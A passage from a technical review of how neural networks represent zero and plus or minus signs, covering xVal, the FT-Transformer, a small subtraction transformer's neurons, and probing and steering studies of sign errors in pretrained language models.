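Image classification depends much less on biases, since dimming a picture of a dog does not turn it into a different animal. On three smaller benchmarks, Geng and colleagues' bias-free networks scored within 0.3 percentage points of ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they scored 73.8 percent against 75.4 percent. When the researchers cut the contrast to a tenth, the ordinary network fell to 47.3 percent and the bias-free one stayed at 73.8. Geng and colleagues attribute the small loss in accuracy to images along one ray from the origin sharing a label. They also show that a bias-free network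 cannot fit data in which labels change along a ray, and integers stored as n v are data of that kind.

An offset in the input makes up for the missing biases. The first layer computes

W (n v + b) = n W v + W b

and W b plays the part of a bias. A unit that computes ReLU(p · h), with p the presence reader from above, outputs 1 for every integer and so supplies the next layer with a constant too. These substitute biases switch off when there is no number. Ordinary biases also break the tie at zero, but they stay on when there is no number.

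*Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2024) reports a small experiment on how trained networks respond to shifting and scaling. Oursland trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, then altered the inputs to their activation functions. The ReLU network kept its accuracy of about 98 percent when he scaled these inputs to anywhere from 10 to 200 percent of their original size, but only when he shifted them by no more than about 2 or 3 percent of each unit's range. He concludes that networks measure distances from learned boundaries. The tolerance of scaling is weak evidence for this, because scaling every hidden unit by the same factor would leave the answer unchanged in any such network, apart from the effect of the output biases.

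### Separating zero from −1 and 1

Giving zero a vector of its own does not make it easy to pick out. A linear yes-or-no test on h = n v + b computes

w · h + c = (w · v) n + (w · b + c)

which is a straight line in n. Its value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1. If the test is positive at 0, it must therefore be positive at −1 or at 1 as well, so no single threshold isolates zero.

A network can distinguish zero from negative and positive integers by using three competing outputs. Let x be the integer as read from the activations, and let the logits be −x for "negative", a constant offset c for "zero" and x for "positive". "Zero" has the highest logit when c is greater than |x|, so c must be strictly between 0 and 1 for this to happen only at x = 0. If c is 0, all three logits tie at x = 0, and if c is 2.5, the network labels every integer from −2 to 2 as zero.

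Setting c = 0.5 puts the boundaries halfway between the integers. When x is 0, "zero" gets a probability of only 45 percent because the logits are close together. Multiplying all three logits by 10 raises that probability to 99 percent without moving the boundaries.

In a transformer whose unembedding has no bias, the constant c has to come from the activations. The token for "zero" needs an unembedding vector u with u · v = 0 and u · b = c. Without the offset, all three logits would be 0 when n is 0. Normalisation at this stage doesn't change the ranking of the logits, because dividing h by its length scales all three equally.

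If the only outputs are plus and minus, zero has to get one of those signs, and a small subtraction network can output plus for it. Counts are simpler because they have no negative values. Zero is at the end of the line, so a single threshold is enough to separate it from the other counts.

### xVal scales one vector by the value

Golkar and colleagues designed xVal to feed numbers to language models trained on scientific data. It replaces every number in the text with the same placeholder token and multiplies that token's embedding vector u by the number's value x. The model then adds a position vector p, as it does for every token, so the input at a number is

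x u + p

At x = 0, only the position vector p remains. Adding p lets a number's size survive normalisation, but it does not mark the presence of a number, because every token has a position vector. Zero is still distinguishable from text because xVal multiplies the embeddings of non-number tokens by 1, which leaves them unchanged. A later layer would have to recognise zero from the absence of a token embedding.

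The multiplication has two side effects at zero. Training masks some tokens, and the model predicts them from the rest. When the masked token is a number, its value is also replaced with 1, because multiplying by a hidden zero would erase the mask's vector. Zeros also contribute nothing to the training of u, because a change in u changes the input in proportion to x, which is 0.

In xVal, one output component predicts the next token, which determines whether there is a number, and another predicts the value. The value component can therefore output 0 without ambiguity. It has a bias by default, but removing the bias made no significant difference on a temperature-forecasting task.

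Golkar and colleagues found that the trained model approximately followed the curve x/√(1 + x²), up to a constant factor, and that the curve was nearly identical at every position. Because the curve flattens, they rescaled all numbers to lie between −5 and 5. Under the formula, the component along u is 0.97 at 4 and 0.98 at 5. If the integers from −1,000 to 1,000 were rescaled to this range, the components of consecutive integers would differ by 0.005 near zero but by only about 0.00004 near 1,000.

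xVal did well on tasks where an approximate answer is enough. On expressions that combined two to four numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication, its R² was above 0.9999, against 0.935 to 0.998 for encodings that write numbers as text tokens. It did badly when the answer had to be exact. In one test, the model had to look up a number between −3 and 3 that appeared earlier in the text. xVal reproduced the number to three significant figures 6 percent of the time, while an encoding with one token per number did so 99.9 percent of the time. xVal's mean squared error was still lower, at 0.003 against 0.007.

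A later version of the paper adds multi-scale configurations that use more than one token per number. The extra tokens tended to improve predictions of planetary orbits but made the model worse at handling values absent from its training data. None of these tasks tests zero separately, so the results do not show whether recognising zero by elimination causes errors.

### The FT-Transformer has an offset for each column

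Tables of data raise the problem of several variables directly. Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data*, introduced the FT-Transformer, which turns each column of a table into a token. For a numerical column j with value x_j, the token's vector is

T_j = x_j W_j + b_j

This model represents a number n in column j as n v_j + b_j, where each column has its own direction v_j and offset b_j. A zero in column j gives b_j, which identifies the column. AutoInt, an earlier model of the same kind, has no offsets, so a zero in any column gives the zero vector.

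Every row of a table has the same columns, so a network could still compare the tokens and infer that column 4 is zero if it is the only column unaccounted for. But this requires attention across all the tokens, because an MLP working on one blank token cannot determine which column it came from. Blank or nearly blank tokens can also be common, because standardising a column, as Gorishniy and colleagues did for two of their eleven datasets, moves its average to zero.

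To test the offsets, the researchers tuned and trained a version without them on eight of the datasets and averaged 15 runs. They conclude that the offsets are necessary for good performance. On Higgs, a dataset of simulated particle physics, accuracy was 72.9 percent with the offsets and 72.7 percent without, while AutoInt scored 72.5 percent. The small difference on Higgs would be expected if the network can identify blank columns by elimination. The test also doesn't show that the gain comes from zeros in particular, because b_j helps to identify the column whenever x_j is small.

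Gorishniy and colleagues had to remove the first normalisation from the first transformer layer to get good results. This may be because normalising x_j W_j + b_j would compress large values, as the angle formula shows. When Golkar and colleagues switched off a normalisation step in the first block of their xVal model, the average error on temperature forecasting did not change. They explain that the values in that dataset were small enough for the normalisation to be almost linear.

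Later work on tables has kept this tokenizer, including *Unlocking the Transferability of Tokens in Deep Models for Tabular Data* (2023). *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Tabular Data in Deep Learning* (2023) describes W_j as representing the column's value and b_j as representing the column itself, and tests whether representing the column matters when a model masks some of the columns during training. Masking before the offset is added leaves b_j in place, so the network can still identify the missing column, while masking afterwards removes b_j. The results were almost the same, with average ranks of 1.54 for masking before and 1.46 for masking after. This could again be because the network can infer the missing columns from those that remain.

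### Empty images in a vision network

Designers chose the offsets in xVal and the FT-Transformer. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) looked for a representation of zero in a network not designed or trained to handle numbers. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. It classified 48.6 percent of new photographs correctly.

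Nasr and Nieder then showed the network 600 images containing 0 to 4 dots. The images with 0 dots showed only a plain dark background. In a standard set, all the dots had the same radius. One control set held the total area, density and brightness of the dots constant, and another varied their shapes. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activity depended on the number of dots and did not depend significantly on the set.

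Of the 37,632 units in the last layer before the classifier, 3,939 passed this test, and 20 percent of those were most active for the empty image. On average, their activity fell with each added dot, from zero to three. Nasr and Nieder take this ordering as evidence that the network places zero next to 1 on a number line, because a unit that only detected the absence of dots could respond equally to one dot and to two. The results were similar for images with up to 30 dots, where 23 percent of the selective units were most active for the empty image.

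The ordering is weaker evidence than it seems, because any unit whose activity falls as the image fills up will respond most to an empty image. The control sets rule out total dot area as an explanation for the differences between 1, 2, 3 and 4 dots, but not for zero, because an empty image has no dot area to match to the others. The units may therefore respond to how little the image contains as well as to the number of dots.

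Untrained networks had such units too. With random weights, 17 percent of the units were number-selective, and 33 percent of those preferred zero. Their responses were much more variable than those in the trained network, and more of the units preferred one end of the range. Training on photographs seems to have made the responses more reliable, but units can prefer the empty image without it.

The activity for an empty image also depends on constants inside the network. If the background pixels are exactly zero, a bias-free network produces no activity. Nasr and Nieder's network normalises each unit by subtracting an average, which can leave a unit active when its input is blank. Because every empty image is identical, the researchers multiplied the units' outputs by random noise to get varied responses. The noise could affect only units that were already active.

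To test whether the zero-preferring units carry useful information, the researchers trained a classifier on the activity of the number-selective units to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 80 percent of the time overall and 96.6 percent of the time when zero was involved. They then trained another classifier to identify the number of dots and set all the zero-preferring units to 0. Its accuracy on empty images dropped significantly, but did not change when they silenced the same number of other selective units, so the added classifier relied on the zero-preferring units. The original network classifies photographs and does not output a count, so the experiment does not test whether the network itself uses these units.

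## How a small transformer computes a plus or minus sign

The answer to 16 − 46 is negative, although 16 and 46 are both positive. A network that writes its answer as a sign followed by a number has to compute the sign first. It could represent the sign internally in at least three ways.

### Three codes for sign

Two of the codes are the layouts from the earlier two-dimensional example. The first has a single magnitude direction, with positive and negative integers at opposite ends. The second has one direction for the sign and another for the size |n|. The third code uses two ReLU neurons with outputs ReLU(n) and ReLU(−n), so one is active only for positive integers and the other only for negative ones.

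| n | One signed direction | Size and sign | ReLU pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | (3, −1) | (0, 3) |
| −1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |

A linear function can recover n but not |n| from the signed direction, and |n| but not n from the size-and-sign code. The ReLU pair gives |n| as the sum of its two outputs, and it also gives n, because

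n = ReLU(n) − ReLU(−n)

The sign is easiest to read from the size-and-sign code, where 1 and −1 are as far apart along the sign direction as 100 and −100. In the other two codes, the gap between an integer and its negative grows with the integer's size, so the sign is hardest to read for integers close to zero.

In a trained network, the distance between the vectors for n and −n would distinguish the size-and-sign code from the signed direction and the ReLU pair, but not those two from each other. The midpoint of the vectors would distinguish them, even if there is an offset. With a signed direction, the midpoint is the vector for zero, while with a ReLU pair it moves away from that vector as n grows.

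We can also view the signed direction as a compressed ReLU pair. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store more features than they had dimensions. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the networks fitted four features into two dimensions as antipodal pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions along one line. Paired features interfere when both are present at once. "How positive" and "how negative" are never both above zero, so they can share a line without interfering, and two ReLU neurons can separate them again. Elhage and colleagues also report that small ReLU networks can compute absolute values while storing more features than they have dimensions.

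### A transformer for two-digit subtraction

One researcher trained a single-layer transformer to answer questions of the form a − b =, where a and b are integers from 0 to 99. (Here b is the second number, not an offset.) For 46 − 16 =, the network should output a plus sign and then 30. Each integer has its own token, so the question and answer together take six tokens.

The network has four attention heads followed by an MLP with 512 ReLU neurons. The heads work in parallel, and each brings in its own mixture of information from earlier positions. The network predicts the answer's plus or minus sign at the equals sign, with 98.5 percent accuracy.

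To subtract, the network has to combine a and b at the equals sign. Head 1 attends only to b, and head 2 only to a. Head 0 puts weights of about 0.6 on b and 0.1 on a, and head 3 does the reverse. Heads 0 and 3 split their remaining weight between the minus sign and the equals sign, which can add only constants because they are the same in every question.

Each head adds something to the input of every MLP neuron. For the neurons that matter to the sign, the amount added is roughly a straight line in the number, and the line for a slopes the opposite way from the line for b. If the heads that read a add m a + p, and those that read b add −m b + q, the neuron receives

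m a + p − m b + q = m(a − b) + (p + q)

The opposite slopes perform the subtraction. Once a head attends to a number, only matrix multiplications lie between that number's embedding and the neuron's input. A straight-line relationship between a and that input therefore means that a linear function with an intercept can recover the integer's value from its embedding, at least approximately.

The researcher later found a bug in the calculation of the separate contributions from each head, so their exact slopes are doubtful. The combined input to each neuron, known as its pre-activation because ReLU has not yet acted on it, did not depend on that calculation. The researcher fitted it directly with the formula

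c₁(a − b) + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that differ from neuron to neuron.

### Neuron 17 fires before the answer is negative

For one of these neurons, number 17, the fit gave c₁ = −0.024 and c₂ = 0.126. Because c₁ is negative, the pre-activation increases as b grows relative to a.

| a − b | Pre-activation | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.074 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.018 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
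| 1 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.126 |
| −1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| −50 | 1.326 | 1.326 |

ReLU sets neuron 17's output to zero when −0.024(a − b) + 0.126 is negative, which happens when a − b is above 5.25. The neuron therefore resembles the negative half of a ReLU pair, but its threshold is shifted, so it is also weakly active for answers from 0 to 5. Small oscillations around the straight line move the actual threshold slightly from question to question.

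A single neuron like this cannot separate −1 from 0, because its output changes only from 0.150 to 0.126. The predicted sign depends on how the outputs of many neurons add up in the logits.

### Why plus is the default

When a is larger than b, the logit is about 20 for the plus token and about 0 for the minus token. As b rises above a, the plus logit falls linearly and the minus logit rises by about the same amount.

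The plus and minus logits mirror each other because of the network's output weights. Each token has a vector of 512 weights, one per neuron, which determine how each neuron affects that token's logit. The vectors for plus and minus are about 149 degrees (0.83π radians) apart, where 180 degrees would make them exact opposites. A neuron that raises the minus logit therefore usually lowers the plus logit.

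The researcher set the embeddings of a and b to zero to find out what the network does without information about the numbers. The plus logit was then 18.6 and the minus logit 6.2, so the network always answered plus. This was correct for 5,050 of the 10,000 possible questions, or 50.5 percent. These include the 100 questions in which a and b are equal, because their answer is written as +0 in the training data.

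The researcher summarises the algorithm as follows, with B₊ and B₋ for the constant parts of the two logits and m for a positive slope:

| Case | Plus logit | Minus logit |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ b | B₊ | B₋ |
| a < b | B₊ − m(b − a) | B₋ + m(b − a) |

On this account, the network outputs a plus sign unless it detects evidence that the answer is negative. Zero provides no such evidence, so it gets a plus sign.

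The formula cannot be exact close to zero, though. With the measured constants, the plus logit is 12.4 higher than the minus logit when a = b, and the difference shrinks by 2m for each unit by which b exceeds a. To get a minus sign for 45 − 46, m would have to be above 6.2, which would lower the plus logit for 0 − 99 to about −600.

Shifted thresholds like neuron 17's could make such a steep slope unnecessary. Suppose all the relevant neurons started to fire when a − b fell to 5.25, and the lead of 12.4 that the constants give plus then shrank by 2.2 for each further unit decrease. The plus logit would still be 0.85 higher at zero, and the minus logit would be 1.35 higher at −1. This is only an illustration, since each neuron has its own threshold and the constants are approximate (they do not quite match the levels of 20 and 0 that the logits reach when a is larger).

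The score of 98.5 percent is also weak evidence that the network handles zero correctly. Questions with a = b make up 1 percent of the total, so a network that got them all wrong could still score 99 percent.

### Testing the account by replacing activations

The researcher counted a neuron as important to the sign if the absolute value of c₁ was above 0.001, which is enough to change the neuron's pre-activation by about 0.2 between 0 − 99 and 99 − 0. Of the 512 neurons, 270 met this threshold. Setting their outputs to zero cut the accuracy on signs from 98.5 to 12.7 percent, while doing the same to the other 242 made almost no difference.

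A score of 12.7 percent is much worse than the 50.5 percent the network would get by always answering plus, so zeroing the 270 neurons must have done more than remove the information about which number was larger. It also removed any constants that these neurons supply, which may have made the network output the wrong sign or even a number token. The experiment shows that the network needs these neurons, but not that it needs them only for the difference a − b.

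The researcher also replaced the pre-activations of all 512 neurons with their straight-line fits, which depend only on a − b, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 98.5 to 97.9 percent, so a − b, after ReLU, is enough for nearly all of the network's performance on signs. A probe could have shown that a − b was readable from the activations, but not that the later weights could produce the right sign from it alone.

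The cut-off may not be necessary. If the plus logit were k(a − b) + k and the minus logit were −k(a − b), for some positive k, the plus logit would be larger by k when a − b = 0 and the minus logit would be larger by k when a − b = −1, without any ReLU. In this network, the attention heads have almost no direct effect on the logits, so a − b has to pass through the MLP, where ReLU cuts it off.

### How the same network finds the size of the answer

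After writing the sign, the network has to predict |a − b|. It uses the sign to do this, although it could instead add the two halves of a ReLU pair. After a plus, head 3 attends to a and head 0 to b, and after a minus they swap. Head 3 therefore always attends to the larger number and head 0 to the smaller one, so the same calculation, larger minus smaller, works for both signs.

The researcher tested this by forcing each of the two heads to attend entirely to its number and switching off the other two heads. The loss (the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token) fell slightly, from 0.0181 to 0.0168. If the sign were wrong, the heads would presumably fetch the two numbers in the wrong order.

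Choosing the right token out of 100 requires finer distinctions than choosing a sign, and a gently sloping line barely changes from one integer to the next. The neurons that handle the size mostly add waves to the line. If x is the larger number and y the smaller, the pre-activation of each neuron is approximately

m(x − y) + c + A₁ cos(ωx + φ₁) + A₂ cos(ωy + φ₂)

Each neuron has one main frequency of 0.33, 0.39 or 0.48 cycles per integer, so its waves repeat roughly every 3.0, 2.6 or 2.1 integers. When the researcher replaced all the pre-activations with these fits, accuracy on the size fell only from 99.94 to 99.92 percent.

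The waves for x and y are separate until ReLU acts on their sum. Its output contains, among other terms, the product of the two waves. Leaving out the constants φ₁ and φ₂, this product is

cos(ωx) cos(ωy) = ½ cos(ω(x − y)) + ½ cos(ω(x + y))

The first term on the right depends only on the difference x − y. The output weights for the number tokens also oscillate at the same frequency as the neuron. The logit for an answer n therefore includes a term proportional to cos(ω(x − y − n)), which is largest when n = x − y.

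One frequency would not be enough to single out the correct answer. At 0.48 cycles per integer, an answer off by 2 scores 97 percent as high as the correct one. If the three frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 3 and an answer off by 2 scores 0.62. The highest-scoring wrong answers are off by 46 or 54 and score 2.23. The linear parts of the neurons could help rule these out, because a rough estimate of size is enough to tell 10 from 56.

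The account of what happens at ReLU is incomplete. The logits appear to depend only on the difference between x and y, which would require the terms in x + y to cancel across neurons, but the researcher did not test whether they cancel. When they replaced the neurons' outputs with the approximation based on products of waves, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent. Multiplying the product term by 2π brought accuracy back to 98.8 percent, but the researcher had no derivation for this factor. The researcher was about 85 percent confident in the overall algorithm.

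### Signs when each digit is a token

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) studied larger numbers. The latest version covers 46 small transformers trained on addition, subtraction or both, 29 of which are more than 99.99 percent accurate. Each digit is a separate token, so no embedding holds the value of a whole number. The network must again produce the answer's sign before any of its digits.

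These networks find the sign by working out borrows, as in subtraction by hand, and do not need a number line. A pair of digits requires a borrow if the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, and no borrow if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the result depends on the next pair to the right. The answer is negative if the leading pair requires a borrow. In 10009 − 20000, the first pair makes the answer negative because 1 is less than 2. In 52341 − 52338, the first three pairs are equal, and the fourth makes the answer positive because 4 is greater than 3.

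When the two numbers are identical, no pair of digits determines the sign. An early model answered such questions with −000000 instead of +000000. With random six-digit numbers, the two are equal in only one in a million questions, so Quirke and colleagues raised the share of these questions in the training data to 0.6 percent. They also added more questions with negative answers, which the early model got wrong more often than those with positive answers. Zero was easier for the two-digit network because 1 in 100 of its possible questions has two equal numbers.

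Some of the models also use the first digit of the question as an early clue to the sign. When only that digit is visible, an 8 or a 9 makes a positive answer more likely, and attention heads at that position already pass this information on. The clue is sometimes misleading, and later steps have to correct for it.

The digits of the answer depend on its sign, as they do in the two-digit network. For example, 10009 − 10000 gives +000009, whereas 10009 − 20000 gives −009991. In the models that both add and subtract, some heads attend to the sign token while the model writes the answer. The model computes candidate digits for addition, positive differences and negative differences in parallel, rather than swapping the two numbers. The last layer combines the signals that determine which candidate to use.

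In one six-digit model, the researchers found that the borrow lies along nearly the same direction for positive and negative answers (cosine about 0.9). The direction for the carry in addition is close to perpendicular to the borrow direction (cosine about 0.21). The researchers did not establish how the residual stream represents the sign itself, so their results are not evidence for any one of the three codes over the others.

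Among the 46 models, Quirke and colleagues found that the accurate ones all used the same basic algorithm, but the heads that carried out its steps differed from model to model. Accuracy could also depend heavily on the random seed. Two six-digit models trained only on subtraction, with the same number of layers, heads and training steps but different seeds, failed on 2 and 3,889 questions per million.

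The two-digit network shows that a transformer can learn to compute a sign from a signed difference and a default, but it comes from a single training run. Another seed might use different heads, put the thresholds elsewhere or make minus the default. The method also depends on having one token per number. With one token per digit, Quirke and colleagues found that the network learned to borrow instead. They don't claim that their algorithm carries over to large language models, and they note that those models add numbers in different ways. None of these small networks receives a negative number as input, because the sign appears only in the answer, whereas a model trained on ordinary text also has to represent the −7 in "−7 degrees".

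## The sign in pretrained language models

Many large language models leave out the minus sign when an answer should be negative. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight base models from the Gemma-2, Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families. Base models are trained to predict the next token of ordinary text but not to follow instructions.

### Eight base models on a − b

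The researchers drew a and b from each model's single-token integers, which are 0 to 9 for Gemma-2 and Qwen3 and 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2. Half of the problems had a > b and half had a < b. The range 0 to 9 allows only 45 problems of each kind, while the other two families got a sample of 2,000 problems in total. Every problem appeared in five prompt formats, from a bare equation to a full instruction. All five ended with "\boxed{", the start of a LaTeX command that marks a final answer, so the model had to give the answer next.

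Most of the models did well on a − b when a was larger than b, and several were nearly perfect. When a was smaller, seven of the eight scored below 15 percent. Rewriting the problems as −b + a produced the same asymmetry, so the difficulty is with negative answers rather than with the form a − b.

Across both kinds of problem, Qwen3-8B scored about 57 percent on subtraction and almost 100 percent on addition. A model that always wrote |a − b| would score 50 percent on subtraction. The 57 percent is slightly puzzling, because a perfect score on one half of the subtraction problems and the reported 4.4 percent on the other half average only 52 percent. The higher figure would make sense if the ten problems with a = b had counted and the model had got them all right, but the researchers say they did not use those problems.

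Jobanputra and colleagues then marked the answers to problems with a < b again, this time ignoring the sign. The table gives the percentage correct, with and without five solved examples in the prompt. The last column is for instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which were trained further on requests and good responses to them.

| Model | No examples | Ignoring sign | Five examples | Ignoring sign | Instruction-tuned |
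|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

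The researchers conclude that the models often compute the right size but omit the sign. Without examples, this describes the two OLMo-2 models well and the others less well. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect when a was larger than b, but its score for size alone fell to 37 percent when a was smaller. If it had only dropped the minus sign, that score would have stayed near 100. Most of these models also make other errors, which the paper does not break down.

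### Solved examples and instruction tuning

The results with examples are better evidence that the sign is missing. With five examples, every model scored at least 87 percent on size, but only Qwen3-14B had a full score of 32 percent or more. With ten examples, Gemma-2-9B got the size right on 224 of 225 prompts but never got the sign right.

Examples did not reliably help with the sign. They raised Llama-3-8B's full score from 8 to 31 percent, but ten examples cut Qwen3-14B's from 64 to 15 percent. Jobanputra and colleagues do not report how many of the examples had negative answers, and a run of answers without signs would make a model more likely to leave the sign out.

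The instruction-tuned models scored between 88 and 100 percent. The researchers suspect that the tuning data taught them to write negative answers. They could check this only for OLMo-2, whose tuning data is public and includes subtractions with a < b. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens, against 20 for the base models, which left them room to work through the problem first.

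### The open brace before the answer

The prompt format may explain part of the missing sign. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that stop in the middle of what would normally be one token. Tokenizers often merge neighbouring punctuation marks, so the last three characters of the Python line "def main():" can form a single token. If a prompt stops after the closing bracket, the colon has to be a separate token. That sequence never appeared in the model's training data, so the model assigns the colon a very low probability.

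Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a piece of code and supplied the beginning of the repetition. Models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families continued correctly only 4 to 7 percent of the time when this beginning ended inside a merged token, compared with 88 to nearly 100 percent when it ended just before that token. One common error was to skip a character.

If a tokenizer has a single token for an open brace followed by a minus sign, ending the prompt with "\boxed{" causes the same problem when the answer is −5. It doesn't affect 5, because these tokenizers do not merge digits with punctuation. The model might therefore omit the minus sign and write 5 instead of −5. More examples would not fix this, since the prompt would still end with the brace. Instruction-tuned models would mostly avoid the problem, because chat formats put special tokens between the prompt and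 the response.

This is only a hypothesis, and it depends on whether the merged token exists in each vocabulary. It also doesn't easily explain why Qwen3-14B scored 64 percent and Qwen3-8B 4 percent on the same prompts, or why most models got so many sizes wrong without examples. A simple test would be to end the prompt before the brace and let the model write the brace itself.

### A probe for the sign of the answer

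Jobanputra and colleagues fitted linear probes to final-layer activations to test whether the models represent the sign that they fail to write. The probes predicted whether the answer was positive or negative. On single-token numbers, they were right 100 percent of the time for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On numbers of up to three tokens, their accuracy was between 99.1 and 99.9 percent for all three models. The researchers conclude that the models encode the sign internally but that this information does not carry over into the output.

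The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Gemma-2 and Qwen3 had only 90 different problems, and a probe had thousands of weights to fit them. Unless some of the 90 vectors are linear combinations of the others, the probe can fit any labelling of the problems, even a random one. The same is true of all 450 prompts, and even the 2,000 problems for Llama are fewer than the roughly 4,000 entries in its vectors.

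A test on held-out problems would answer this objection, but the paper doesn't describe how the researchers separated training and test items. The scores for Llama are all multiples of 0.04 percent, which would fit a test set of 2,500 prompts, a quarter of the 10,000 available. If the split was random, the training set would have contained the same problem in another format for about 99.6 percent of the test prompts. The probe could then succeed by recognising problems from the training set.

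Two changes would settle this question. One is to keep all five versions of a problem together in either the training set or the test set. The other is to give each problem a random label, shared by its five versions, and fit a second probe to these labels. If the second probe also scored close to 100 percent, the original result would provide little evidence about signs.

### Comparing a and b is not the same as choosing a sign

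Even a probe that passed these tests might not be reading a sign. In every problem, "the answer is negative" and "a is smaller than b" are true or false together. Suppose the final activation vector holds the two operands along separate directions and the model has done no subtraction:

h = r + a v₁ + b v₂

A probe vector w with w · v₁ = 1, w · v₂ = −1 and w · r = 0 gives

w · h = a − b

In that case, the probe itself computes the subtraction. The probe would work just as well if the model stored positive operands on a logarithmic scale, because log a − log b has the same sign as a − b.

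A probe fitted to a − b can easily be checked on addition. If it also labels 3 + 8 as negative, it detects that the first number is smaller, since the answer is positive. Changing the wording would be another test. "Subtract 8 from 3" and "3 − 8" have the same answer but give the operands in opposite orders, so the probe's label should change between them only if it detects which number comes first rather than the answer's sign.

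Zero appeared as an operand, as in 0 − 7, but never as an answer, so these results cannot show how the models represent an answer of zero. The vector for 7 − 7 could lie with the positive answers, as in the small subtraction transformer, with the negative ones, or apart from both.

### Minus against plus, and minus against a digit

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, derived a sign direction from unembedding vectors instead of a fitted probe. They subtracted the plus token's vector from the minus token's. Apart from normalisation, the dot product of this direction with the final activation vector equals the minus token's logit minus the plus token's. They studied five instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion parameters.

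Five models were instructed to write a plus or a minus before the answer to each of 48 plain subtractions, and they wrote the right sign in 237 of 240 cases. The researchers computed the lead of the written sign at every layer. In four of the models, this lead always peaked in the last quarter of the network, usually at the last layer. In the other model, Gemma-3-27B, it peaked at layer 5 of 62 in 25 of the 48 cases.

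Readings from early layers can mislead. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the embedding alone favoured minus on all 48 problems, 23 of which had positive answers. This preference came from the token just before the sign, not from the subtraction.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the sign direction affects the signs models write. They used determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts, where models sometimes write one wrong sign in an otherwise correct calculation, and subtracted multiples of the sign direction at chosen late layers. The largest multiple turned 28 to 81 percent of the wrongly written minus signs into plus signs in four of the models, depending on the model and task, but only 3 to 4 percent in the fifth, Phi-4. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed 1 in 923 cases.

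The intervention also made some correct answers wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B, it flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs in the determinants and none of the 72 correct plus signs. The direction therefore affects which sign the model writes but does not separate correct signs from incorrect ones.

In base Qwen2.5-72B, one late MLP raises the logit of the minus token relative to plus, by an average of 3.4 where the text has a minus sign and 1.2 where it has a plus. This is compatible with the finding that base models leave the minus out, because a model can give minus a higher logit than plus and still give a digit such as 5 a higher logit than both. Agarwal and colleagues point out that mathematical writing usually marks negative results and leaves positive ones unsigned. The main alternative to minus after "\boxed{" is therefore a digit, not a plus sign.

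The same comparison would be a more direct test of the claim that base models encode a sign without writing it. If the minus logit were higher for 3 − 8 than for 8 − 3, but still below the logit for 5, the sign information would be affecting the output, but not enough to make the model write the minus. If the minus logit were the same in both cases, the information the probe detects would have no effect on the choice of sign.

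### Negative numbers in the input

No published study appears to have measured how a pretrained language model represents a negative number that it reads, or whether −5 and 5 share a magnitude direction. Most of the evidence is about mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues list sign errors from an earlier linear-algebra benchmark, including writing −(−4) as −4 and giving a negative product for two negative numbers. The −b + a problems reveal little about how a model represents −b, because it can get the positive answers right by subtracting the smaller of a and b from the larger.

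A model can also register a minus sign without attaching it to any number. In 37 determinant problems, early layers of Gemma-3-27B favoured writing another minus after a recent one, by an average of 16.6 logits when the last five characters included a minus. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as shallow copying, which later layers often erase.

The closest work to a study of negative numbers is about the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for a phrase with and without "not" before it. A single direction roughly separated the two sets, which suggests that the model adds a vector for "not" to the vector for the phrase.

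If the minus sign worked in this way, it would add the same vector s to every positive integer:

h(−n) = h(n) + s

The integers −7 and 7 would then share a magnitude direction, and −7 would lie further along it than −3. On a signed number line, −7 lies on the other side of −3. Adding the same vector to every n cannot produce that arrangement, because moving from n to −n takes a step of −2n v, which is different for every n.

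An experiment could fit a probe for size to positive integers and apply it at the digit in −7 and in −3. The order of the two estimates would be more informative than their values, since s might shift both by the same amount. The experiment should also include the 7 in "10 − 7", where the minus is an operator. If that 7 had the same vector as the one in "−7 degrees", the vector would encode only that a minus sign came before the digit, and later computation would have to determine what the minus sign meant.

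## Integers on circles and curved lines

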